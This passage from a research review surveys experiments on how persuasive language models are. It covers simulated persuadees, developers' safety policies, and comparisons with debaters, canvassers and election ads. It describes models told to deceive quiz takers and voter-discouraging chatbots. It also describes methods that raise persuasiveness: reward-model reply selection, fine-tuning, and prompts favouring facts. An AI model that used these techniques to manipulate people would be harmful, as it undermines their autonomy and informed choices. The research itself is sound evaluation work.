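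Language models are poor substitutes for particular people in tests of persuasion. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, each with one reply that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. Their agreement with the real posters ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models misjudged 41% to 46% of the replies. Guessing would misjudge 50%, since half the replies had succeeded.

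Such predictions are hard for people too, but the models' mistakes followed patterns. The models agreed with one another far more than with people. Real posters tended to reward replies that brought in new material, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. Some models were also much easier to persuade than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies, while GLM-4.7 accepted about a third. A developer could therefore make the same persuader look strong or weak by changing the model it tries to persuade.

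AI judges do better, at least when comparing texts. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with 77% of 211 human verdicts on which of two written justifications was more convincing. Like the ratings of Project Debater's speeches, those verdicts do not measure whether anyone changed their mind. People also disagree about what is persuasive. When online judges compared debate excerpts for Robinson and colleagues, their agreement was only 0.19 on a similar scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, although the overall ranking of debaters was stable.

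Anthropic tried to automate its study and found that the models' scores did not correlate well with human judgments. It suspected that models favor their own arguments and are too easily persuaded. Dementaviciute and colleagues report that published automated methods agree strongly with people when they score arguments, but that agreement is mixed for methods that measure changes in belief or behavior.

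The automated tests also rank models differently. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine of them on the same 15 models, with the same simulated persuadee and judge wherever a test needed one. Seven models came first in at least one test. Among the eight tests that gave consistent results when repeated, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Most tests ranked the smallest models near the bottom, but for the five most advanced models, the average correlation was zero.

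Refusals explain some of the low scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of open argument and among the bottom two on all three tests of manipulation. It refused to play MakeMeSay at all, which counted as a score of zero. In a test that asked models to argue for false statements, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the statement in 64% of its paragraphs. When it argued as asked, it convinced the simulated persuadee 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model, but the statements it was willing to defend may have been easier to argue for.

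A low score can therefore mean either that a model is unable to manipulate people or that it refuses to. The difference matters because further training can remove refusals, as the experiment with conspiracy websites showed. Developers can measure ability more directly by testing a model before its final safety training, but outside researchers can usually test only the released version.

### Persuasion in developers' safety policies

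The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy the company uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, listed persuasion as one of four risks that OpenAI would grade from low to critical. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three categories, none of which is persuasion. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. According to the industry group I-COM, the company now relies on terms of service that restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and looks for violations after release. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now see persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue, and called AI's persuasive abilities in politics "still a contested issue".

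Dementaviciute and colleagues note that Google DeepMind now tests its models' ability to manipulate before releasing them, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits providers of the most capable models to assess harmful manipulation. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend using several tasks chosen to match the risk and reporting refusals separately from success. Otherwise, a developer's choice of test could largely determine how persuasive its model appears.

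## Is AI more persuasive than people and campaign advertisements?

In late 2022, language models wrote policy arguments that were about as persuasive as those written by ordinary people. By 2026, the most capable models were more persuasive in typed conversations than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Better models may explain only part of this change, because researchers had also moved from testing short texts to testing conversations.

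### Static messages

The early experiments used static messages, which readers cannot reply to. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues ran three of these experiments with 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022 (*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, 2025). Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a short message and rated the policy again. Some read an argument by OpenAI's GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, others read one by another participant, and a control group read about an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing.

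The AI messages raised support for a smoking ban by 3.6 points, and the human messages raised it by 3.4. On an assault weapons ban, a more divisive subject, the AI messages raised support by 1.8 points and the human messages by 2.4. Neither difference was significant, but the confidence intervals include differences of nearly 2 points, which would be large relative to these effects. In a third experiment, which had no human writers, AI messages on four other policies raised support by 3.2 points.

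The human writers had no particular expertise, so matching them was a modest achievement for the AI. The team asked readers of the AI messages about the gun ban who had probably written them, and 94% chose some kind of human author.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Besides the policy messages, the pool included Goldstein and colleagues' *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), which tested short GPT-3 texts against human propaganda on 4,116 people.

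Results varied considerably between studies. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. They tested whether the model, the subject, and the format (a conversation or a single text) explained these differences. None had a significant effect on its own, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. With only 12 results, a fit that close could easily be due to chance.

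An average of zero is also a poor guide to how persuasive any particular system is, because the pooled results cover both one-paragraph texts by GPT-3 and live conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two of the 12 results are based on people's ratings of how effective a message seemed, rather than on whether it changed their minds.

### A quiz with money at stake

AI looked more promising in conversation. In debates staged by Salvi and colleagues, for example, GPT-4 was more likely than human opponents to increase agreement. But the human persuaders in such experiments often had little reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2026) therefore paid human persuaders for succeeding.

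The team recruited 1,242 people online and made 354 of them persuaders. The other 888 took a ten-question quiz on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Each question had two possible answers, and quiz takers earned money for correct ones. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader received a secret, randomly chosen instruction to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker picked the answer they were arguing for. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might or might not be helpful.

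| | Correct answers with a human persuader | Correct answers with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% | 55.1% |

People who worked alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised that score more than humans did when it helped, and lowered it more when it deceived. Its lead over humans was larger when it deceived, perhaps because a score of 70% can fall further than it can rise.

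Across all questions, quiz takers chose the persuader's assigned answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Each question had two answers and the persuader was randomly assigned one to defend, so a persuader with no influence would have scored about 50%. Relative to that baseline, Claude's effect was 17.5 points and the humans' was 9.9, which makes Claude's effect about 1.8 times as large.

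Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by roughly one point per question, while the humans' persuasiveness held steady. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. A single exchange may therefore overstate AI's advantage over human persuaders when the audience can sometimes tell that the AI is wrong.

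A follow-up experiment with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 replicated only part of the result. The team did not recruit new human persuaders, so it compared DeepSeek with those from the earlier experiment, using the trivia and illusion questions that both quizzes contained. Quiz takers followed DeepSeek 62.6% of the time and humans 59.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive only when arguing for wrong answers (34.7% against 28.2%), and even that gap might reflect differences between the people in the two experiments. DeepSeek had clear effects in the randomized comparison with people who worked alone, raising the share of correct answers by 8.3 percentage points when it was truthful and lowering it by 17.5 points when it was not.

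The human persuaders in this study had an incentive to persuade, but they were not selected for their skill at it. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues looked for people who were good at persuading. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they had people discuss one of ten British policy proposals by text with a partner who tried to persuade them. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the people being persuaded did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI persuaders were six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, instructed to focus on providing information.

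The table gives effects in points on a 0 to 100 attitude scale, compared with a control conversation.

| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | £24 | About 13 conversations in a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
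| 56 elite debaters | £30 | Issues three weeks in advance, 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The selected laypeople had won through four elimination rounds, in which the organizers kept those who persuaded their partners most. They were one and a half times as persuasive as the random laypeople, so the selection worked. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. Besides the prizes for the best performers, the selected laypeople and the debaters earned a bonus for every conversation. It averaged about £8 and was larger the more persuasive they were relative to AI.

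AI raised agreement by about 13 points, more than 1.5 times as much as the debaters did. It had the larger effect on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen them. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the human groups.

The team then tried to help the debaters catch up. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI, read its instructions, and review their old conversations, each marked with how much it had persuaded the other person. They could also stop at any point in a conversation and see what the AI would have written.

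After the coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. They trailed the AI models in the same study by 6.0 points before the coaching and by 4.1 points afterwards. (AI's lead over the debaters is only 4.6 points in the table because that figure pools AI's results from three studies.) The coaching lasted only eight hours, and debaters who trained for months might have improved more.

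A few people could be much more persuasive than average, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two studies. They made two estimates for each debater who returned for coaching. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with an average of 13.9 points for AI in those studies.

This does not quite rule out that someone could match the AI. Before the coaching, each debater held only about 18 conversations, too few to measure one person's effect precisely. The statistical model therefore pulled each estimate toward the average for that person's group, which makes outstanding individuals harder to detect. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI's average, fewer than the 16 or so that chance alone would have produced if everyone had been exactly as persuasive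 as AI. People who can beat the AI at this task are probably very rare, at least in groups like these.

### Chatbots and election advertisements

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on the harder task of changing people's preferences between candidates during an election. They recruited 2,306 people before the 2024 US presidential election, 1,530 before the 2025 Canadian federal election and 2,118 before the 2025 Polish presidential election.

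Participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strong support for one candidate) to 100 (strong support for the other). They also chose what mattered most to them and explained why. Half of the Americans chose a personal quality, such as integrity, and everyone else chose a policy issue. A chatbot received these answers and argued for a randomly chosen candidate over three rounds of messages. The American chatbot could search the internet for current information.

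None of the participants in these election experiments had a neutral conversation, so the main results are differences between people who talked to opposing chatbots. For Canada and Poland, the figures below come from chatbots that were free to use facts and evidence.

| Election | Difference in candidate preference (0 to 100 scale) | Difference in stated votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
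| United States | 2.9 | 3.1 for Harris, 2.2 for Trump |
| Canada | 10.0 | 8.4 for Carney, 9.8 for Poilievre |
| Poland | 9.9 | 9.5 for Trzaskowski, 6.3 for Nawrocki |

If the two chatbots in an election were equally persuasive, each accounted for half of the difference, or about 1.4 points in the United States and 5 in Canada and Poland, averaged across all participants. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already agreed with them and had a larger effect on people who did not.

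*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* instead reports a larger shift among Harris voters. Lin and colleagues' regression tables fit Waldron's version better, because they show a larger difference between the two chatbots among people who started out closer to Trump.

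A rough comparison suggests that one conversation with a chatbot was at most about twice as persuasive as one advertisement in an American presidential race. Across supporters and opponents, the average effect was about 1.4 points for the chatbots and 1.2 points for the 2016 advertisements that Coppock and colleagues tested. For stated votes, half of each American difference is between 1.1 and 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for an advertisement. The comparison is rough because the studies used different scales in different years. Waldron puts the effect at roughly four times that of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, but he uses the 3.9-point shift, which is for the more successful of the two chatbots and only for the voters who had the most room to move toward its candidate.

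In the American experiment, the difference between the chatbots was larger when they discussed policy (about 3.8 points) than when they discussed the candidates' personal qualities (2.0 points). Advertisements that discussed only policy might also do better than average, so this result does not show how chatbots compare with the best advertisements.

The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, possibly because fewer voters there had firm opinions of the candidates. Trump and Harris were among the most familiar people in American politics by the autumn of 2024. However, the advertising experiments used for comparison are American, so they cannot show whether advertisements would also have worked better in Canada and Poland.

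The largest shifts came in Lin and colleagues' experiment with about 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. In this experiment, participants with strong views could be assigned to a control conversation. Among strong opponents, a chatbot that argued for legalization raised support by 14.8 points, but only 99 strong opponents took part, and the confidence interval runs from 6 to 24 points. Among strong supporters, a chatbot that argued against legalization lowered support by 5.6 points. People with more moderate views talked to a chatbot that argued either for or against legalization, and the two groups ended up 22.7 points apart. Human canvassers have also had more success with ballot measures than with candidates in general elections.

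The American conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote. Lisa Argyle, a computational social scientist at Purdue University, told Science News that a chatbot changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate, but not their view of their own. The main scale cannot distinguish a change in one view from a change in the other. Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu raised this problem in the published referee reports on *Persuading Voters Using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), noting that a score of 50 could mean equal support for both candidates, equal dislike or no interest in either. They also suggested that making people weigh the candidates against each other might inflate the effect, though they accepted that voting forces the same choice.

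The chatbots were also instructed to encourage their candidate's supporters to vote and to discourage opponents from voting. In the United States, supporters rated their likelihood of voting about 2.5 points higher after the conversation than before it. The attempts to discourage opponents had no detectable effect.

### How fair are the comparisons?

The contest with the debaters was typed, which favors AI. The AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The debaters could not paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner had finished, as a campaigner on WhatsApp could. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. AI's advantage therefore seems to depend on how much it can write in the time available. That advantage still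 matters wherever persuasion happens by text, and American campaigns now send billions of text messages in each election cycle.

The result is less informative about persuasion in person. Canvassers are used to talking with people, but in the test they had to type, so they couldn't use their voice or facial expressions, or notice a listener's hesitation. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the partner's values, or questions and listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest, and AI's lead over them was 6.0 points, which suggests that the humans did not lose simply because they tried to compete on facts. But a personal story may lose much of its force when a stranger types it, so this does not show that AI would beat a good canvasser on the doorstep. The experiments also left out experienced salespeople, negotiators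 and politicians, as well as friends and doctors, whose advice people may accept because they already trust them.

The people being persuaded were paid volunteers, whether they talked to a person or an AI. This probably makes both more persuasive, but it may help AI more. A study participant has a reason to read a 294-word reply, while a voter at home might skip it and answer a shorter message.

People's expectations may also have favored the chatbots over advertisements, since viewers know which side a campaign advertisement is on. Nature Asia reports that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, but the instructions for American participants described it as neutral and non-judgmental, according to the methods published by Lin and colleagues.

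Finally, a conversation takes far more of a voter's time than an advertisement does. David Rand, a senior author of the election study, said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that the American result was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. The conversations lasted about six minutes, as long as twelve 30-second advertisements, and the experiment did not test the effect of showing voters twelve advertisements.

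## How much do model size, training and instructions matter?

A developer who wants a more persuasive model can build a larger one, train an existing one further, or change its instructions. Researchers studied size first because language models had improved at many other tasks as they grew.

### Size and static messages

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, or adjustable numbers. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared 24 models in an experiment with 25,982 Americans in spring 2024. Twenty-two were open models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. The team trained these on the same 10,000 examples of following instructions, so that differences in later training would not be mistaken for effects of size. The other two were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.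 Their developers keep the sizes secret, so the team assumed 300 billion parameters for each.

Every model wrote three arguments of about 200 words for each of ten policies, such as abolishing the electoral college. Participants read one argument or none and then gave their opinion. A message from a model of average size raised agreement by 5.8 points, and the effect grew with the logarithm of the parameter count:

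gain in points = 1.26 × ln(new size ÷ old size)

Under this formula, the gain depends on the ratio between the two sizes. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters adds 1.26 × ln(10), or 2.9 points. Going from 70 billion to 700 billion adds the same amount but requires ten times as many extra parameters. Adding 63 billion parameters to a 700-billion-parameter model gains only about 0.1 points.

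In direct comparisons, neither GPT-4 Turbo nor Claude 3 Opus was significantly more persuasive than a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. But each model had at most about 1,080 readers on average, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 2 points.

A logarithmic curve flattens but never stops rising. The team also tried other curves, and an S-shaped one fitted slightly better. It predicts that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, while the logarithmic formula above predicts 2.9 points. The data hardly distinguish the two curves (their average prediction errors were 1.40 and 1.47), and both forecasts extend beyond the sizes the team assumed for its largest models. The preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), reported a scaling law and an imminent ceiling. The published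 version dropped the term "scaling law" from its title and described the ceiling as a possibility.

The case for a ceiling also rests on why the larger models did better. The team gave each message one point for being legible, one for staying on topic and one for arguing the correct side. Models that averaged 2 or less had no estimated persuasive effect. Once the team adjusted for this score, size no longer significantly predicted persuasion. Neither did message length, readability, or moral or emotional language. Much of the apparent benefit of size may therefore have come from small models failing to write a usable argument. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect scores, so they could not improve in this way. But the scores were not randomly assigned, so they may reflect some other quality that the team did not measure.

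### Size in conversation

Larger models might have a bigger advantage in conversation than in a short text, which gives a capable model little chance to use its abilities. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in the three British experiments in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They collected 76,977 responses to conversations with 19 models on 707 political issues. The first experiment mainly compared models of different sizes, the second tested training for persuasion, and the third compared four commercial models, two of which were versions of GPT-4o.

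The team measured scale by computing power, the number of arithmetic operations used in a model's initial training. For the open models, this is about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A smaller model can therefore take more computing power to train than a larger one. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters took about twice as much as Qwen 1.5 with 14 billion, because its developer trained it on almost four times as much text.

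| Models | Gain from ten times the computing power (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models that the team trained identically for conversation | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models that developers had trained for conversation in their own ways | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The second row is the best estimate of the effect of scale alone, since every model received the same later training. The third row combines the effect of scale with that of each company's own later training. Its interval is wide, so scale may still make commercial models more persuasive, but it clearly did not determine which of them was most persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5, which used an estimated five times as much computing power, and 9.1 for Grok 3, which used about twelve times as much.

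An older version of GPT-4o, from August 2024, reached only 8.6 points. The team believes the two versions were the same scale and differed only in their post-training. In a head-to-head comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. Scale adds 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computing power, so a developer would need about 160 times as much computing power to gain 3.5 points from scale alone. OpenAI has not published what it changed, so the comparison shows how much post-training can matter but not which part of it made the newer version more persuasive.

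Larger models were also more persuasive in the static-message study, and each tenfold increase in size made a bigger difference there than in the conversation experiments. This is probably because the static-message study included much smaller models, some of which could barely write an argument. The smallest model in the conversation experiments had 500 million parameters, seven times as many as the smallest in the static-message study.

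### Training a model to persuade

In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of training on open Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained the models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

The other method used a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. The team trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 further conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. On each turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This added 2.3 points to a starting effect of 7.3.

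Picking the best of several replies can make up for a weaker model. If the quality of replies follows a bell curve and the scorer never makes a mistake, the best of 12 will be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average. Real scorers make mistakes, so the gain is smaller. It also depends on how much the replies differ, since picking from 12 nearly identical replies helps little. The reward model helped commercial models less, adding an average of only 0.6 points to their starting effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this may be because those models' replies varied less.

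In Hackenburg and colleagues' preprint, using a reward model to choose among replies raised the small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The larger Llama model used about 50 times as much computing power, which should add 3.1 points at the rate for identically trained models, so the reward model helped the small model roughly as much as that increase in scale would. The abstract gives 51% as the largest increase in persuasiveness from post-training, which fits this case. The gain from the reward model was 32% for the two Llama models together and about 6% for the commercial models.

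Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with limited computing resources could use this method to build highly persuasive systems without a developer's safeguards. Many open models of this size can run on a laptop. But the small model matched GPT-4o only when a specially trained version of GPT-4o chose its replies. Someone copying the experiment would need a scorer of similar quality and tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions had been measured. The study did not test whether a small scorer would work as well.

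Instructions are much easier to change. Of the eight sets of instructions, the best told the models to concentrate on facts and evidence. It made them 27% more persuasive than the basic request did, a gain of 2.3 points, which is as much as the reward model added to the Llama models. The second-best set added 1.4 points, and some sets made the models less persuasive than the basic request did.

The team also estimated how persuasive an AI could be if it combined the best model, training and instructions with personalization, although personalization contributed little. They chose the combination using one part of the data and measured its effect in another, so that chance results would not inflate the estimate. The estimated effect was 15.9 points overall and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed, compared with an overall effect of 9.4 points for the average condition. These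 gains came with more inaccurate claims.

### A smaller study with the opposite result

Dalmiere and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning made a model more persuasive and that a later stage of preference optimization added nothing. They randomly assigned 835 Americans to five groups. Each person read ten static texts, on subjects such as statehood for Puerto Rico, and rated their agreement before and after each one. One group read neutral texts. The other four read arguments tailored to the reader, written by GPT-4 or by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at one of three stages of training.

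| Source of the texts | Average shift | Shift beyond neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 | – |
| Llama trained on conspiracy websites | 0.103 | 0.046 |
| The same, then trained on persuasive arguments | 0.178 | 0.122 |
| The same, then trained on pairs of better and worse arguments | 0.185 | 0.129 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 | −0.002 |

Training on persuasive arguments increased the average shift by 73%, or 0.30 standard deviations. After subtracting the shift that neutral texts produced, the effect was about 2.6 times as large as before training.

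This training may have helped here and not in the British experiments because the models started from different points. Dalmiere and colleagues began with a model that had just learned to imitate conspiracy websites, so it could learn a lot from examples of ordinary arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues began with models that could already hold a conversation and argue a case. The preference training also used much less information than the reward model did. Its pairs came from the same collection of arguments as the previous stage, and it judged arguments by how much individual readers' views had changed, which depends on the reader as well as the argument.

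GPT-4's result is harder to accept, because GPT-4 Turbo's messages were among the most persuasive in the much larger static-message study. In a supplementary analysis, Dalmiere and colleagues even estimate that GPT-4 did better than neutral text at each of the three starting attitudes they examined, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly identical averages in the table. Their study was not preregistered, and its data did not meet several assumptions of the planned analysis. The study is reasonable evidence that fine-tuning can improve a weak persuader, but poor evidence of how persuasive GPT-4 is.

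### Comparing commercial models

Most people who use AI to persuade will choose a ready-made model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven such models in two experiments with 19,145 people. The chatbots discussed either a $15 federal minimum wage or in-state college tuition for immigrants without legal status. In the August 2025 experiment, they argued for the tuition policy or against the higher wage, and in the November experiment they argued against the participant's existing view.

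The table shows how many more people in every hundred took the chatbot's side than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

| Models (August, then November) | Tuition, August | Wage, August | Tuition, November | Wage, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.4 | 15.9 | 19.3 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 | 20.9 | 14.1 | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 19.0 | 11.7 | 15.8 | 14.5 |
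| Grok 4 both times | 18.8 | 12.7 | 12.0 | 10.7 |

These figures look larger than the British ones partly because they count people instead of averaging attitudes. Someone who moves from neutral to mild agreement counts as one person won over, even if the change would be small on a scale from 0 to 100. In August, a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds won over 13.5 people in 100 on tuition, fewer than any of the chatbots did.

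Claude models came first in every column. Grok 4 came last in three of the four, and GPT-4.1 was slightly lower in the other. Some gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but the order was similar on both issues.

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive, but their experiments cannot establish this because the models also differed in many other ways. Grok 4 was tested in both August and November, which allows a rough comparison of the two generations. The other August models ranged from 1.0 percentage point behind Grok 4 to 3.6 ahead, while their November successors were all between 2.9 and 7.3 ahead. This fits with the newer models being more persuasive, but the gaps might also have widened because the November participants all started out opposed to the chatbot's position.

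Instructions also had a large effect, which the overall ranking doesn't show. Half of the conversations in each experiment used a plain request to persuade, and half used the instructions about facts and evidence that had worked best in Britain. In November, GPT-5 won over 20.4 people in a hundred with the plain request but 11.0 with the other instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 17.4 to 20.3. Claude's higher average therefore comes from GPT-5's poor results with the instructions about facts and evidence. GPT-4.1 had also done worse with these instructions in August, falling from 17.1 to 12.7, so GPT-5's drop is probably not due to chance. The same instructions had helped GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in the British experiments, so a prompt that makes one model more persuasive may make a later model from the same company less persuasive.

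### Capability and size are different things

In an earlier version of their report for the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu and colleagues described conversations between AI models and 8,913 people about nine subjects, including nuclear power and self-driving cars. The model tried to move participants away from their initial view, and they rated their agreement from 1 to 10 before and after the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4 moved 63% of them in the intended direction and about 15% in the opposite direction. For Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters, the figures were 41% and 28%.

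More capable models succeeded more often. Liu and colleagues measured capability by averaging scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. Size predicted success much less well. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1, with 405 billion, both succeeded 47.2% of the time.

This can be reconciled with the British results, because post-training can improve a model's test scores without making it larger. Capability may therefore correlate with persuasiveness among commercial models even when size does not. Still, the correlation comes from about ten models built by different companies, and a company that trains its models to reason well may also train them to be more engaging in conversation. The success rates are probably too high, because the study measured them without a control group, though this matters less for comparisons between models.

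### Later models

The most recent of these models to be tested on people were those in the contest with champion debaters. Their effect was about 13 points, compared with 10.6 for the models in the earlier British experiments under similar instructions. The increase may be due to better models, but the debaters' choice of issues may also have contributed.

Much of the other evidence on newer models comes from tests in which an AI plays the person being persuaded, and these simulated people are easier to persuade than real ones. In the Shanghai tests, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded with 94% of simulated participants, compared with 63% of people. The link between capability and persuasiveness was also less clear when Liu and colleagues tested ten newer models on a simulated voter. ByteDance's Seed-OSS, with 36 billion parameters, changed the voter's decision in 92% of conversations, compared with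 65% for GPT-5.2.

Results also depend on how the simulated persuadee makes decisions. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 had little success in manipulation games against persuadees that updated their beliefs strictly by the rules of probability, but often succeeded against persuadees with more human-like biases. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), Gemini 3.1 strongly influenced a smaller Google model, Gemma 4, in two settings, but in a third it moved Gemma in the opposite direction from the one intended. Claude Opus 4.6 had no measurable effect on either of the two models it tried to persuade.

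## Do conversation, personal tailoring, voice or video add to the effect?

The evidence for an added persuasive effect is strongest for conversation. In the largest experiments, a typed conversation with a language model was about one and a half times as persuasive as a short text by the same model. Giving the model facts about the person it is trying to persuade adds much less. Fewer studies have tested voice and video, and most give little reason to expect a large gain.

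### A conversation or a single message

In two of their British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some participants a 200-word static message instead of a conversation. GPT-4o's message raised agreement by 6.1 points, and a conversation raised it by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message raised agreement by 6.9 points and a conversation added 3.6. The additional gains from conversation are very unlikely to be due to chance.

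The conversations had other advantages besides being interactive. They lasted nine minutes on average, while most adults can read 200 words in about a minute. The model could therefore make many more arguments, and participants had to keep thinking about the issue to reply. A fairer test of interaction would compare a conversation with a long text containing the same arguments.

The chatbot about genetically modified food came close to such a test and did no better than a page that showed all its counterarguments at once. That chatbot could give only prepared answers, so a language model that responds to unexpected objections might do better. But AI's lead over the coached debaters also disappeared when the AI had to write at their length and speed, even though it could still answer whatever people said. Much of the benefit of conversation may therefore come from the amount of material it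 delivers. Conversation would still be useful to a persuader, since someone who wouldn't finish a 2,000-word essay may read the same material in ten installments.

### An experiment in which conversation added little

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear benefit from conversation. They ran two experiments in May 2024, one about immigration (1,862 Americans) and one about politics in school classrooms (1,819). GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view, and people with neutral views got an argument for one side. The control groups read or chatted about board games.

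The team tested four versions of the persuasion:

| Version | Format | Did GPT-4 have the person's details? |
|---|---|---|
| Generic message | One text | No |
| Tailored message | One text | Yes |
| Direct persuasion | Six-turn conversation | Yes |
| Motivational interview | Six-turn conversation | Yes |

Motivational interviewing is a counseling technique in which the interviewer asks questions that help people find their own reasons to change. Argyle and colleagues told GPT-4 not to introduce any arguments of its own in this version.

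The researchers expected the effects to grow from the top of the table to the bottom, partly because of the elaboration likelihood model, since people who have to reply should think harder about the arguments. Instead, the first three versions had similar effects. The motivational interview was generally the weakest and had no significant effect on views about immigration. Most effects were between 2.5 and 4 points on a 100-point scale.

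These results conflict less with the British ones than they seem to. If a conversation is 50% more persuasive than a message, and a message moves people by 3 points, a conversation moves them by 4.5, a gain of only 1.5 points. Argyle and colleagues had about 310 people per version in each experiment, and they acknowledge that they might have missed a difference of 1 to 1.5 points. Still, their estimates showed no sign of a consistent advantage for conversation, and in some comparisons the single messages did better.

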